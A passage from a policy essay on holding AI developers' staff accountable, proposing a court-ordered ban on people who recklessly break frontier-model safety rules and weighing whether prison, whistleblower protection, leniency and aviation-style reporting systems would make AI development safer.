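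The best design for AI probably combines parts of all three. A regulator would bring the case, a court would decide it on the civil standard, and developers would check the resulting list of banned people. This wouldn't require a conviction or a new system of agency judges.

### What would a banned person be unable to do?

A ban from "the AI industry" would be hard to apply because it is unclear which jobs it covers. Banks, hospitals and newspapers all use AI, so a broad reading could exclude an engineer from most software jobs, while a narrow one could fail to cover the person who gives the orders.

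| Work covered | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All AI work | Nearly any return to the field | Covers harmless jobs, such as improving a hospital's appointment system |
| Training frontier models | Building the most capable systems | Leaves the person free to test, secure or release them |
| Access to unpublished weights | Theft, leaks and unauthorised runs | Doesn't affect an executive who never touches the weights |
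| Managing frontier work | Ordering or approving dangerous decisions | Doesn't affect a careless engineer who manages nobody |

The court should choose from the last three according to what the person did. The scope of a ban also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Under the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill, as The Standard describes it, the threshold for an advanced system would start at 10^25 operations and the department's secretary would adjust it every year. A banned engineer could then take a lawful job in March and find it forbidden the following January. A ban should therefore use the threshold in force at the time of the order, unless the court agrees to change it.

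A ban should require recklessness. Bans protect the public from what someone may do next, and a manager who ignores warnings is dangerous even if nobody can prove she knew a rule was being broken. Simple negligence would be too low a standard for a ban lasting years, because good engineers make mistakes.

An AI statute should set maximum terms for bans and make the court give reasons for the term it chooses. In 2007, three executives of Purdue, the manufacturer of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers, without admitting that they had known about the company's misleading marketing. The health department excluded them from federal health programmes for 20 years, and later cut this to 12. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court accepted that the department could exclude them for such an offence, but sent the case back because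 the department hadn't adequately explained why the ban was so much longer than those in earlier cases.

### A model clause

A workable clause might read:

1. The regulator may ask a federal court to bar a person from restricted work at frontier developers. The court may do so if it finds each of the following more likely than not:
   - The person broke a safety rule, or caused or allowed a developer to break one when they had the power to prevent it.
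   - They knew of the breach, or consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a gross departure from proper conduct.
   - The breach created a serious danger, or kept from the regulator information it needed to judge one.
   - The person is likely to create a similar danger if they continue in restricted work.
2. Restricted work means training, testing, securing or releasing a frontier model, having access to its unpublished weights, or directing anyone who does these things. Job title and pay make no difference.
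3. The court must choose the narrowest restriction and shortest term that will remove the danger. The maximum is five years for recklessness and ten for knowledge.
4. In an emergency, the regulator may suspend a person for up to 30 days by giving them written reasons and the evidence. A judge must hear any challenge within ten days. Only a court may extend the suspension.
5. The person may see the evidence, question witnesses and appeal. After half the term, they may ask the court to let them return, with or without conditions.
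6. The regulator must publish the name of each barred person, the work covered and the end date. Developers must check this list before giving anyone restricted work.
7. A person who knowingly breaks a ban commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A developer that gives a barred person restricted work must pay up to 1% of its annual revenue, unless it checked the list and had no reason to suspect the breach.
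8. No court may bar a person for expressing an opinion, publishing lawful research or making a legally protected report.

The engineer who connected a test machine to the internet to install a package suspected that the model could use the connection. She recklessly broke a rule, and a model with internet access during a hacking test is a serious danger. The court must still decide whether she is likely to do it again. If it was her first lapse and she told the security team that afternoon, the court should refuse the ban and leave her employer to retrain her. If she had done it twice before and received written warnings, the court could bar her from testing frontier models for two years. She could still work on the developer's billing software or build a small medical-imaging model elsewhere.

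A reckless executive needs a different restriction. For example, the head of testing might tell her on Friday that the biological-weapons tests are probably unfinished and that he can confirm this by Wednesday. If she orders the release for Monday anyway and the tests turn out to be incomplete, the court should bar her from approving releases and from managing anyone who approves them. Barring her from using the model's weights would achieve nothing, because she never used them.

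Her explanation would affect the length of the ban. If she tells the judge that any competitor would have done the same, he has good reason to expect her to do it again. Four years would be reasonable, and after two she could ask to return on condition that a second officer approves every release.

### Limits under the US Constitution

The government can't take away someone's livelihood without due process, which normally means notice of the case and a fair chance to answer it. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his security clearance in the 1950s partly because of statements by informants whom he could not question. He lost his job as a result and couldn't find other work in aeronautics. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that officials had no clear authority to revoke his clearance without letting him question the informants. To prevent similar unfairness,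 the model clause lets the person see the evidence and question witnesses. The judge could hear evidence that is too dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a weapon, in private with the defendant present.

A regulator can sometimes suspend a person before holding a hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court unanimously upheld the immediate suspension of a bank president whom a grand jury had indicted, even though he might wait 90 days for a decision on his challenge. The indictment gave some assurance that the suspension wasn't baseless. There would be no such check if an AI regulator acted alone on the day of an incident, so the clause requires a hearing within ten days.

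Congress also can't choose which people to ban. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. A 1959 statute made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party to serve on the governing board of a labour union. Archie Brown, a San Francisco dock worker and open Communist, did so, and a jury convicted him. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the provision by five votes to four. It held that Congress could exclude people who commit specified acts from union office, but that courts had to decide who had committed them.

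A law barring Sam Altman by name from AI work would probably fail under *Brown*. So would one barring everyone who worked at OpenAI in July 2026, since it would treat membership of a group as proof of guilt. Companies get less protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that named the Russian software firm Kaspersky and banned federal agencies from using its products, because Congress was protecting government computers rather than punishing the firm.

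Whether a ban is "punishment" also determines if prosecutors can still bring a criminal case. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a banking regulator had fined three Oklahoma bankers and barred them from the industry. Prosecutors then charged them over the same loans, and the bankers argued that this punished them twice. The Court disagreed because Congress had meant the sanctions to be civil, and only the clearest proof could show that they were criminal. It added that a ban may deter people without being a criminal punishment.

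*Brown* and *Hudson* are hard to reconcile. *Brown* treated a ban as punishment even though its purpose was to prevent future harm, while *Hudson* treated one as civil, partly because courts had not traditionally regarded such bans as punishment. An AI law should therefore make any ban depend on future danger and keep it proportionate. A lifetime ban for a single lapse would be much easier to challenge, especially if its sponsors had told voters that it would punish technology executives.

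The First Amendment also limits employment bans. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it blocked far too much lawful speech. A ban that stopped an engineer from using a chatbot or writing about AI safety would be open to the same challenge.

### Limits in Europe

European law gives people a stronger right to work. Article 15 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation. Under Article 52, any restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law.

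The European Convention on Human Rights has no general right to work, but its court has reviewed occupational bans under the right to private life. Lithuania barred former KGB officers from many jobs for ten years, including jobs at private banks and security firms. Two of them, by then a tax inspector and a prosecutor, challenged the law. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the court found it disproportionate to exclude them from so much of the private sector, particularly as the law came years after they had left the KGB. An AI ban would be easier to justify because it would rest on a person's own violation. But barring a junior engineer from the whole industry for ten years could still be hard to defend, because a narrower ban might remove the danger.

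Germany already has something close to the model clause. A criminal court can bar someone from a profession for one to five years if they abused it or grossly violated its duties, and if the court expects them to commit further serious offences. It can make the ban permanent if five years wouldn't be enough. The court can suspend the ban on probation after one year if the danger seems to have passed. During the ban, the person can't practise through somebody who follows their instructions, so an executive couldn't run a laboratory through her deputy.

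### He Jiankui's return

The best-known scientist to receive a ban of this kind is He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethical-review documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000.

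Chinese authorities also barred him for life from working in assisted-reproduction services, from public research funding and from applying for permits to work with human genetic material, but they didn't bar him from other scientific work. He left prison in April 2022, and by the end of the year he was setting up a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In 2023 a private university in Wuhan appointed him to run an institute of genetic medicine. The next year he told the Mainichi, a Japanese newspaper, that he had resumed editing human embryos in the laboratory. He said he was using discarded embryos and had no plan for a pregnancy.

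By 2025 he had announced no more births, so the ban may have worked where its terms were clearest, but its effect can't be separated from that of prison, notoriety and later Chinese rules on gene editing. The ban on public money didn't stop his research, since he could look for private donors, and a frontier AI developer has even less need of government grants.

His Hong Kong visa is a more useful example. In February 2023 the city granted him a visa under a scheme for attracting talented workers, which didn't ask applicants about criminal convictions. Officials cancelled the visa after he announced it, and then added the question. Almost everyone in biology knew what he had done, but the people processing his application had no duty to check. An AI ban would need the duty in clause 6 for the same reason, particularly for engineers who have never been in the news.

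One could also see his return as a success. A scientist who has served his sentence and works on muscle disease may do some good, and a well-drafted AI ban should also leave offenders room to do useful work. His embryo research is more troubling because it is close to the work that sent him to prison. Under the model clause, a court could have forbidden it during the ban or allowed it only under supervision.

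### Objections to a ban

Few people know how to train or secure a frontier model, so each ban removes skills that may be hard to replace. Safety teams would lose the most, because their members deliberately run dangerous tests and so have more chances to break a rule. These losses are a good reason to require recklessness for a ban and to let banned people do other work, but not to spare someone who has ignored repeated warnings, since her scarce skills make her more able to do damage.

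A banned engineer could also move abroad. The United States can restrict what its citizens do in other countries. In October 2022 the Commerce Department told American citizens and permanent residents not to support the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence, and some companies withdrew American staff. A similar rule could bar a banned American from working at a foreign AI laboratory. It wouldn't apply to a foreign engineer who went home, and many of the industry's researchers are foreign. Allied governments could agree to recognise each other's bans, but a rival government might welcome the engineer. Even so, he would lose access to the developer's current model weights and computers, which may be worth more to him than his own expertise.

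Changing a job title is an easier way to evade a ban. A barred head of training could become a "strategy adviser" and sit in the same meetings. The clause covers directing the work whatever the title, and regulators could compare job descriptions with access logs and approval records if they had the power to inspect them. The Sanders-Casar bill would give them that power by requiring chartered companies to open their systems, staff and facilities fully to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Inspectors would still miss some informal phone calls, but an adviser would find it hard to run a training project with hundreds of staff without appearing in the records.

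Political misuse of bans is a more serious problem. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and later opposed a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance in 1954, after hearings that dwelt on this opposition and his past links with Communists. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, but lost his influence over nuclear policy. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Secretary cancelled the decision, citing a flawed and unfair process.

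An administration could use an AI ban in the same way against a researcher who criticises its policy or an executive who funds its opponents. Mowshowitz had a similar fear about Musk and the 2024 permit system. A developer might also give the regulator a damaging file on an employee who had reported it. The model clause guards against these abuses by giving the decision to a court, requiring a breach of a safety rule, and protecting opinions and lawful reports. But frontier safety rules are so detailed that a hostile regulator could probably find a breach by almost anyone and ignore the same breach by its friends.

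A judge should be able to dismiss a case if the person shows that the regulator chose them because of their views or because they made a protected report. That is difficult to prove, so the regulator should also have to publish every case it investigates and drops, without naming the people involved. If it pursued a critic for an unfinished test after dropping five similar cases, her lawyers could show the judge those five. Emergency suspensions need the closest scrutiny, because even a 30-day suspension could keep a critic away from her work during an election or a vote in Congress.

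## Would the threat of prison make AI development safer?

The threat of prison would probably make AI development safer if violators expected regulators to catch them and if people could report honest mistakes without fear of prosecution. Otherwise it could do harm, because regulators learn about many dangers only when someone at a developer writes them down or speaks up. No frontier AI safety law carries a prison term yet, so the evidence comes from other crimes and other dangerous industries.

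### The comparison with drunk driving

The economist Dean Baker argues for prison in a 2026 article for Common Dreams. He says AI executives knowingly risk other people's lives and property for money, and would take fewer risks if they could go to jail. He compares them to drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for making an accident far more likely, whether or not one happens.

Baker focuses on disasters smaller than human extinction, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls and causing fatal crashes. He thinks any particular disaster of this sort is extremely unlikely, but there are so many possible ones that some will probably happen.

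Research on drunk driving supports part of his argument. In 2015 the economist Benjamin Hansen compared drivers in Washington State whose breath tests were just above the legal limit with drivers just below it. The two groups were almost equally drunk, but those above the limit faced much heavier penalties, and they reoffended up to 17% less often. In 2009 Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa pooled studies of roadside police checkpoints and estimated that the checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by about 17%.

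Police can measure a driver's breath alcohol within seconds, and drivers know the limit. AI has no comparable test for whether a company's safeguards were "appropriate", though a ban on internet access during hacking tests is nearly as clear. Baker also doubts that President Trump's Justice Department would prosecute AI companies in the public interest, so he relies on the states and on civil lawsuits. If he is right about the Justice Department, a federal offence with a 20-year maximum sentence would deter few executives for now.

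### Certainty and severity

Since Cesare Beccaria wrote about punishment in the eighteenth century, deterrence theorists have distinguished between the certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment. The simplest way to combine certainty and severity is to multiply them. A 2% chance of ten years in prison and a 20% chance of one year both give an expected sentence of 0.2 years. Durlauf and Nagin compare policies that have the same expected sentence but different mixes of certainty and severity.

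A 2% chance of ten years in prison and a 20% chance of one year are equally bad for someone who cares only about expected prison time. But a convicted executive also loses her job and reputation, however short her sentence. If she considers those losses as bad as three more years in prison, the expected penalty is equivalent to 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 years for the longer sentence and 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 years for the shorter one, about three times as much.

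Nagin, in *Deterrence*, gives such informal costs as one explanation for what the research shows, which is that certainty deters much more than severity. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

- In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more. People with two qualifying convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.
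- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offending didn't fall noticeably when people turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood thought they were more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

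Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence has little effect, if any. On this evidence, raising the maximum sentence for an AI offence from five years to 20 would do much less than hiring inspectors.

Visible policing has a better record. When police in one experiment doubled their patrols at high-crime places, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. But the effect depends on the crime. After German soldiers arrested the Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Breaking an AI safety rule is more like fraud, because a patrol can't see it from the street. An inspector would need access to test results and computer logs to detect violations.

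Nagin also points out that the evidence that certain punishment deters crime concerns the chance of getting caught. It doesn't show that imprisoning people who are caught deters crime better than fining them. Most of this research covers street crime. An executive with lawyers and weeks to decide may weigh the risks more carefully than a car thief, but she may also be confident that her model is safe.

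### What deters corporate crime?

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that is closer to the AI case. It covers 265 studies of how laws, penalties and regulation affect offending by companies and the people who act for them, and averages their results where possible. The table gives some of these averages, from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. A positive correlation means there was less offending where the measure was stronger, and a correlation of 1 would be a perfect relationship.

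| Measure | Offender | Results averaged | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.095 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
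| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Both intervals for punitive sanctions include zero, so the studies don't establish that punishment alone deters anyone. Combined measures have a statistically significant but small effect, with a correlation of 0.114, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending.

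The evidence on regulating companies is contradictory. Taken together, the 18 correlations weakly link regulation to more offending, but eight results from studies that compared groups show a large reduction, averaging 0.87 standard deviations. Less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) later analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that had a significant effect on companies, and the effect wasn't consistent. Combined measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some education or cooperation, alongside other kinds of enforcement.

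Two years later, the same team used these data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) to warn against averaging studies of such a loosely defined subject. "Corporate crime" can mean anything from filing a form late to running a price-fixing cartel. "Punitive sanctions" is also a broad category, so the weak results don't prove that prison fails to deter executives, but they do make it risky to pass a law with long prison sentences and no inspectors.

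### Will people stop writing things down?

The calculation above assumes that longer sentences don't change the chance of conviction. At an AI company they may, because most of the evidence would come from what employees write. If a ten-year sentence made staff so careful about what they wrote down that the chance of conviction fell from 20% to 1%, the expected sentence would be 0.1 years, compared with 0.2 years for a one-year sentence at the original 20%.

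An offence of recklessness makes this problem worse, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. A commenter on the online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* warned similarly that, under a negligence standard, companies might avoid producing evidence that their models are dangerous. Ignorance wouldn't protect them under no-fault liability. This is a good reason to fine companies without requiring proof of fault, but not to imprison people without it.

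At least one frontier developer, Google, has already limited its records. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages for an antitrust case. In 2024 another judge wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Both cases were civil, so companies have reasons to keep fewer records even without the threat of prison. How much further they would go under a criminal law is unknown.

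Legislators can require specific tests and records, so that a missing test report is itself a violation and an executive can't protect herself by not ordering the test. But no rule can make an engineer write down a private doubt or admit to a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

### A nurse who reported her mistake

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In December 2017 she gave a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died, according to EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case*. Vaught promptly reported the error, as the hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a qualitative study of nurses' reactions to the case.

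Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 the jury convicted her of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison but received three years' probation.

It is debatable whether this was an honest mistake. Vaught had overridden the controls on an electronic medicine cabinet, and prosecutors listed ten errors, including missing a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. The district attorney's office said she had ignored her training, according to Reporting Texas (2022). The jury included a longtime nurse and another health professional, according to a defence of the verdict quoted in KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict*.

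Hospital and nursing leaders predicted that nurse RaDonda Vaught's conviction would make care less safe. Begley (2022), in *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, expected a "chilling effect" on the culture of safety. AACN (2022), an association of critical-care nurses, expected less timely and honest reporting. A year later, a hospital executive said in *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that one such case can destroy trust that took years to build. These people know hospitals well, but they offered predictions and impressions, and none of them compared the number of error reports before and after the verdict.

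*Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* surveyed 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. It found that 52% agreed that they feared "judicial issues" if they reported an error, and 62% believed that reporting one could cost them their professional registration. These figures measure only attitudes, but they suggest that an AI employment ban could discourage reporting as much as the threat of prison. Vaught avoided prison but lost her licence, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes nursing as a career she can never return to.

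Supporters of an AI offence can reply that requiring recklessness would exclude honest mistakes. That requirement would have spared Vaught the homicide conviction, since the jury didn't find her guilty of reckless homicide. But she would still have been tried, and an engineer deciding whether to report a mistake may fear a trial almost as much as a conviction.

### How aviation protects people who report

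In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks before and reported it to their company, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or the suspension of her licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

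In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported incidents, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. They filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone.

The reverse happened in the Netherlands after prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes that incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by about half in 2002, when the case was in court. Neither country had a comparison group, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. But this is better evidence than the predictions about nurses because it is based on counts of actual reports.

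Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Whichever system Congress chooses should protect individuals as well as companies.

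If an engineer connects a test machine to the internet, reports it the same afternoon and helps to close the connection, prosecutors should be unable to charge her with recklessness or use her report against her. The regulator could still require retraining, and she would lose the protection if she had broken the rule knowingly or if someone had been seriously hurt. An executive who orders an untested release shouldn't qualify at all, since she could otherwise take the risk deliberately and avoid prosecution by reporting it afterwards.

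### The L'Aquila scientists

Prosecution can also change what experts are willing to tell the public. By early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met a civil-protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to assess the risk. In a television interview before the meeting, De Bernardinis said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, a claim that seismologists reject. An earthquake on 6 April killed 309 people. Some relatives said official reassurance had persuaded victims to stay indoors instead of going outside after a tremor, as local families traditionally did.

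In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge blamed them for a superficial assessment and misleading reassurance, though many scientists abroad thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts but upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed both results a year later.

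The first verdict led the head of the national risk commission and several colleagues to resign. In January 2013, after an expert bulletin about tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials advised people to leave their homes, and thousands spent the night outside. No serious earthquake followed. The verdict may have made the officials more cautious, but one case isn't enough to show that it did.

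An AI safety researcher who tells her board that a model is probably safe is in a similar position to the experts. A statute should protect her honest scientific judgement even if it turns out to be badly wrong, particularly if she recorded her reasons and doubts. It shouldn't protect an executive who turns "probably safe, with these exceptions" into a public promise that there is no danger.

### Whistleblowers and leniency

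Regulators can also learn about violations from an employee who reports someone else. SB 53 already lets certain employees in California sue over retaliation, but federal law has no equivalent for AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with sponsors from both parties, would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI security weaknesses or violations. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also protect them if they reported that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no AI law.

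In late September 2026, Grassley asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill quickly, but it was still pending on 5 November. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had backed it. The committee says AI companies allegedly use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discourage people from speaking up.

A law against retaliation protects a whistleblower's job but doesn't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. That matters because the person who knows most about a violation has often taken part in it. An engineer who started a forbidden release and then reported it could keep his job under Grassley's bill and still go to prison if the release were a crime.

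US antitrust law rewards companies for reporting their own crimes. Since 1993, the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel has generally been able to avoid criminal charges for itself and its cooperating employees. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the programme reduced the formation of cartels by 59% and increased their detection by 62%, though he had to infer these figures from a model because undiscovered cartels can't be counted. Leniency is worth more when the penalty is severe, so the threat of prison may persuade someone to come forward even if it deters few people on its own.

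The law could grant immunity to the first employee at an AI company who reports a concealed violation and cooperates fully. Everyone involved would then have reason to worry that a colleague might report first. The law should exclude whoever led the violation, so that an executive could not use the immunity to shift the blame onto junior staff.

### Would cautious people leave?

The threat of prison might drive careful people out of AI and leave the work to people who worry less. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses make exit plans after RaDonda Vaught's conviction* describes nurses who wanted to leave after the verdict, but their plans are weak evidence that they actually left.

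The evidence about company directors is better. Naaraayanan and Nielsen found in 2021 that greater personal legal risk deterred people from serving as independent directors in India. The evidence about civil liability for doctors is mixed. Kessler, Sage and Becker found in 2005 that limits on malpractice claims increased the number of doctors in American states by about 3%, but a later study of Texas found no increase. None of this research shows that the people who left were more careful than those who stayed.

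The threat of prison could also drive out more reckless managers than careful ones. Suppose a careful manager faces a 0.1% chance of conviction and a reckless one faces 5%. The reckless manager's risk is 50 times as high, so he has more reason to leave, unless the careful one is far more afraid of prison. A criminal law could also help the careful manager persuade colleagues, because "we could both go to prison for this" is a strong argument in a launch meeting. She can use it only if the rules are clear enough for her to know that she is following them.

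### Would developers move abroad?

It is easier to find companies that have threatened to leave over regulation than companies that have left. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. A 2017 research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules had small effects on trade and business location compared with other factors, although industry has long said such rules will drive factories overseas.

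A prison sentence could have a stronger effect than a pollution rule, because an executive can't pass it on to customers the way a company can pass on the cost of following the rule. Some industries can also move easily between countries. Changpeng Zhao's cryptocurrency exchange, Binance, left China and then Japan, and for years had no official headquarters. American prosecutors still charged Zhao because the exchange served American customers. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to a crime involving its anti-money-laundering controls and served four months in prison.

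Most frontier developers depend on American customers, investors and data centres, so they would gain little by moving abroad if a federal law covered anyone who sells a frontier model in the United States. Developers could escape state laws more easily by moving staff, though a state can also regulate what companies sell to its residents. The greater risk is a small team that rents computing power abroad, doesn't need American customers and could move in a week.
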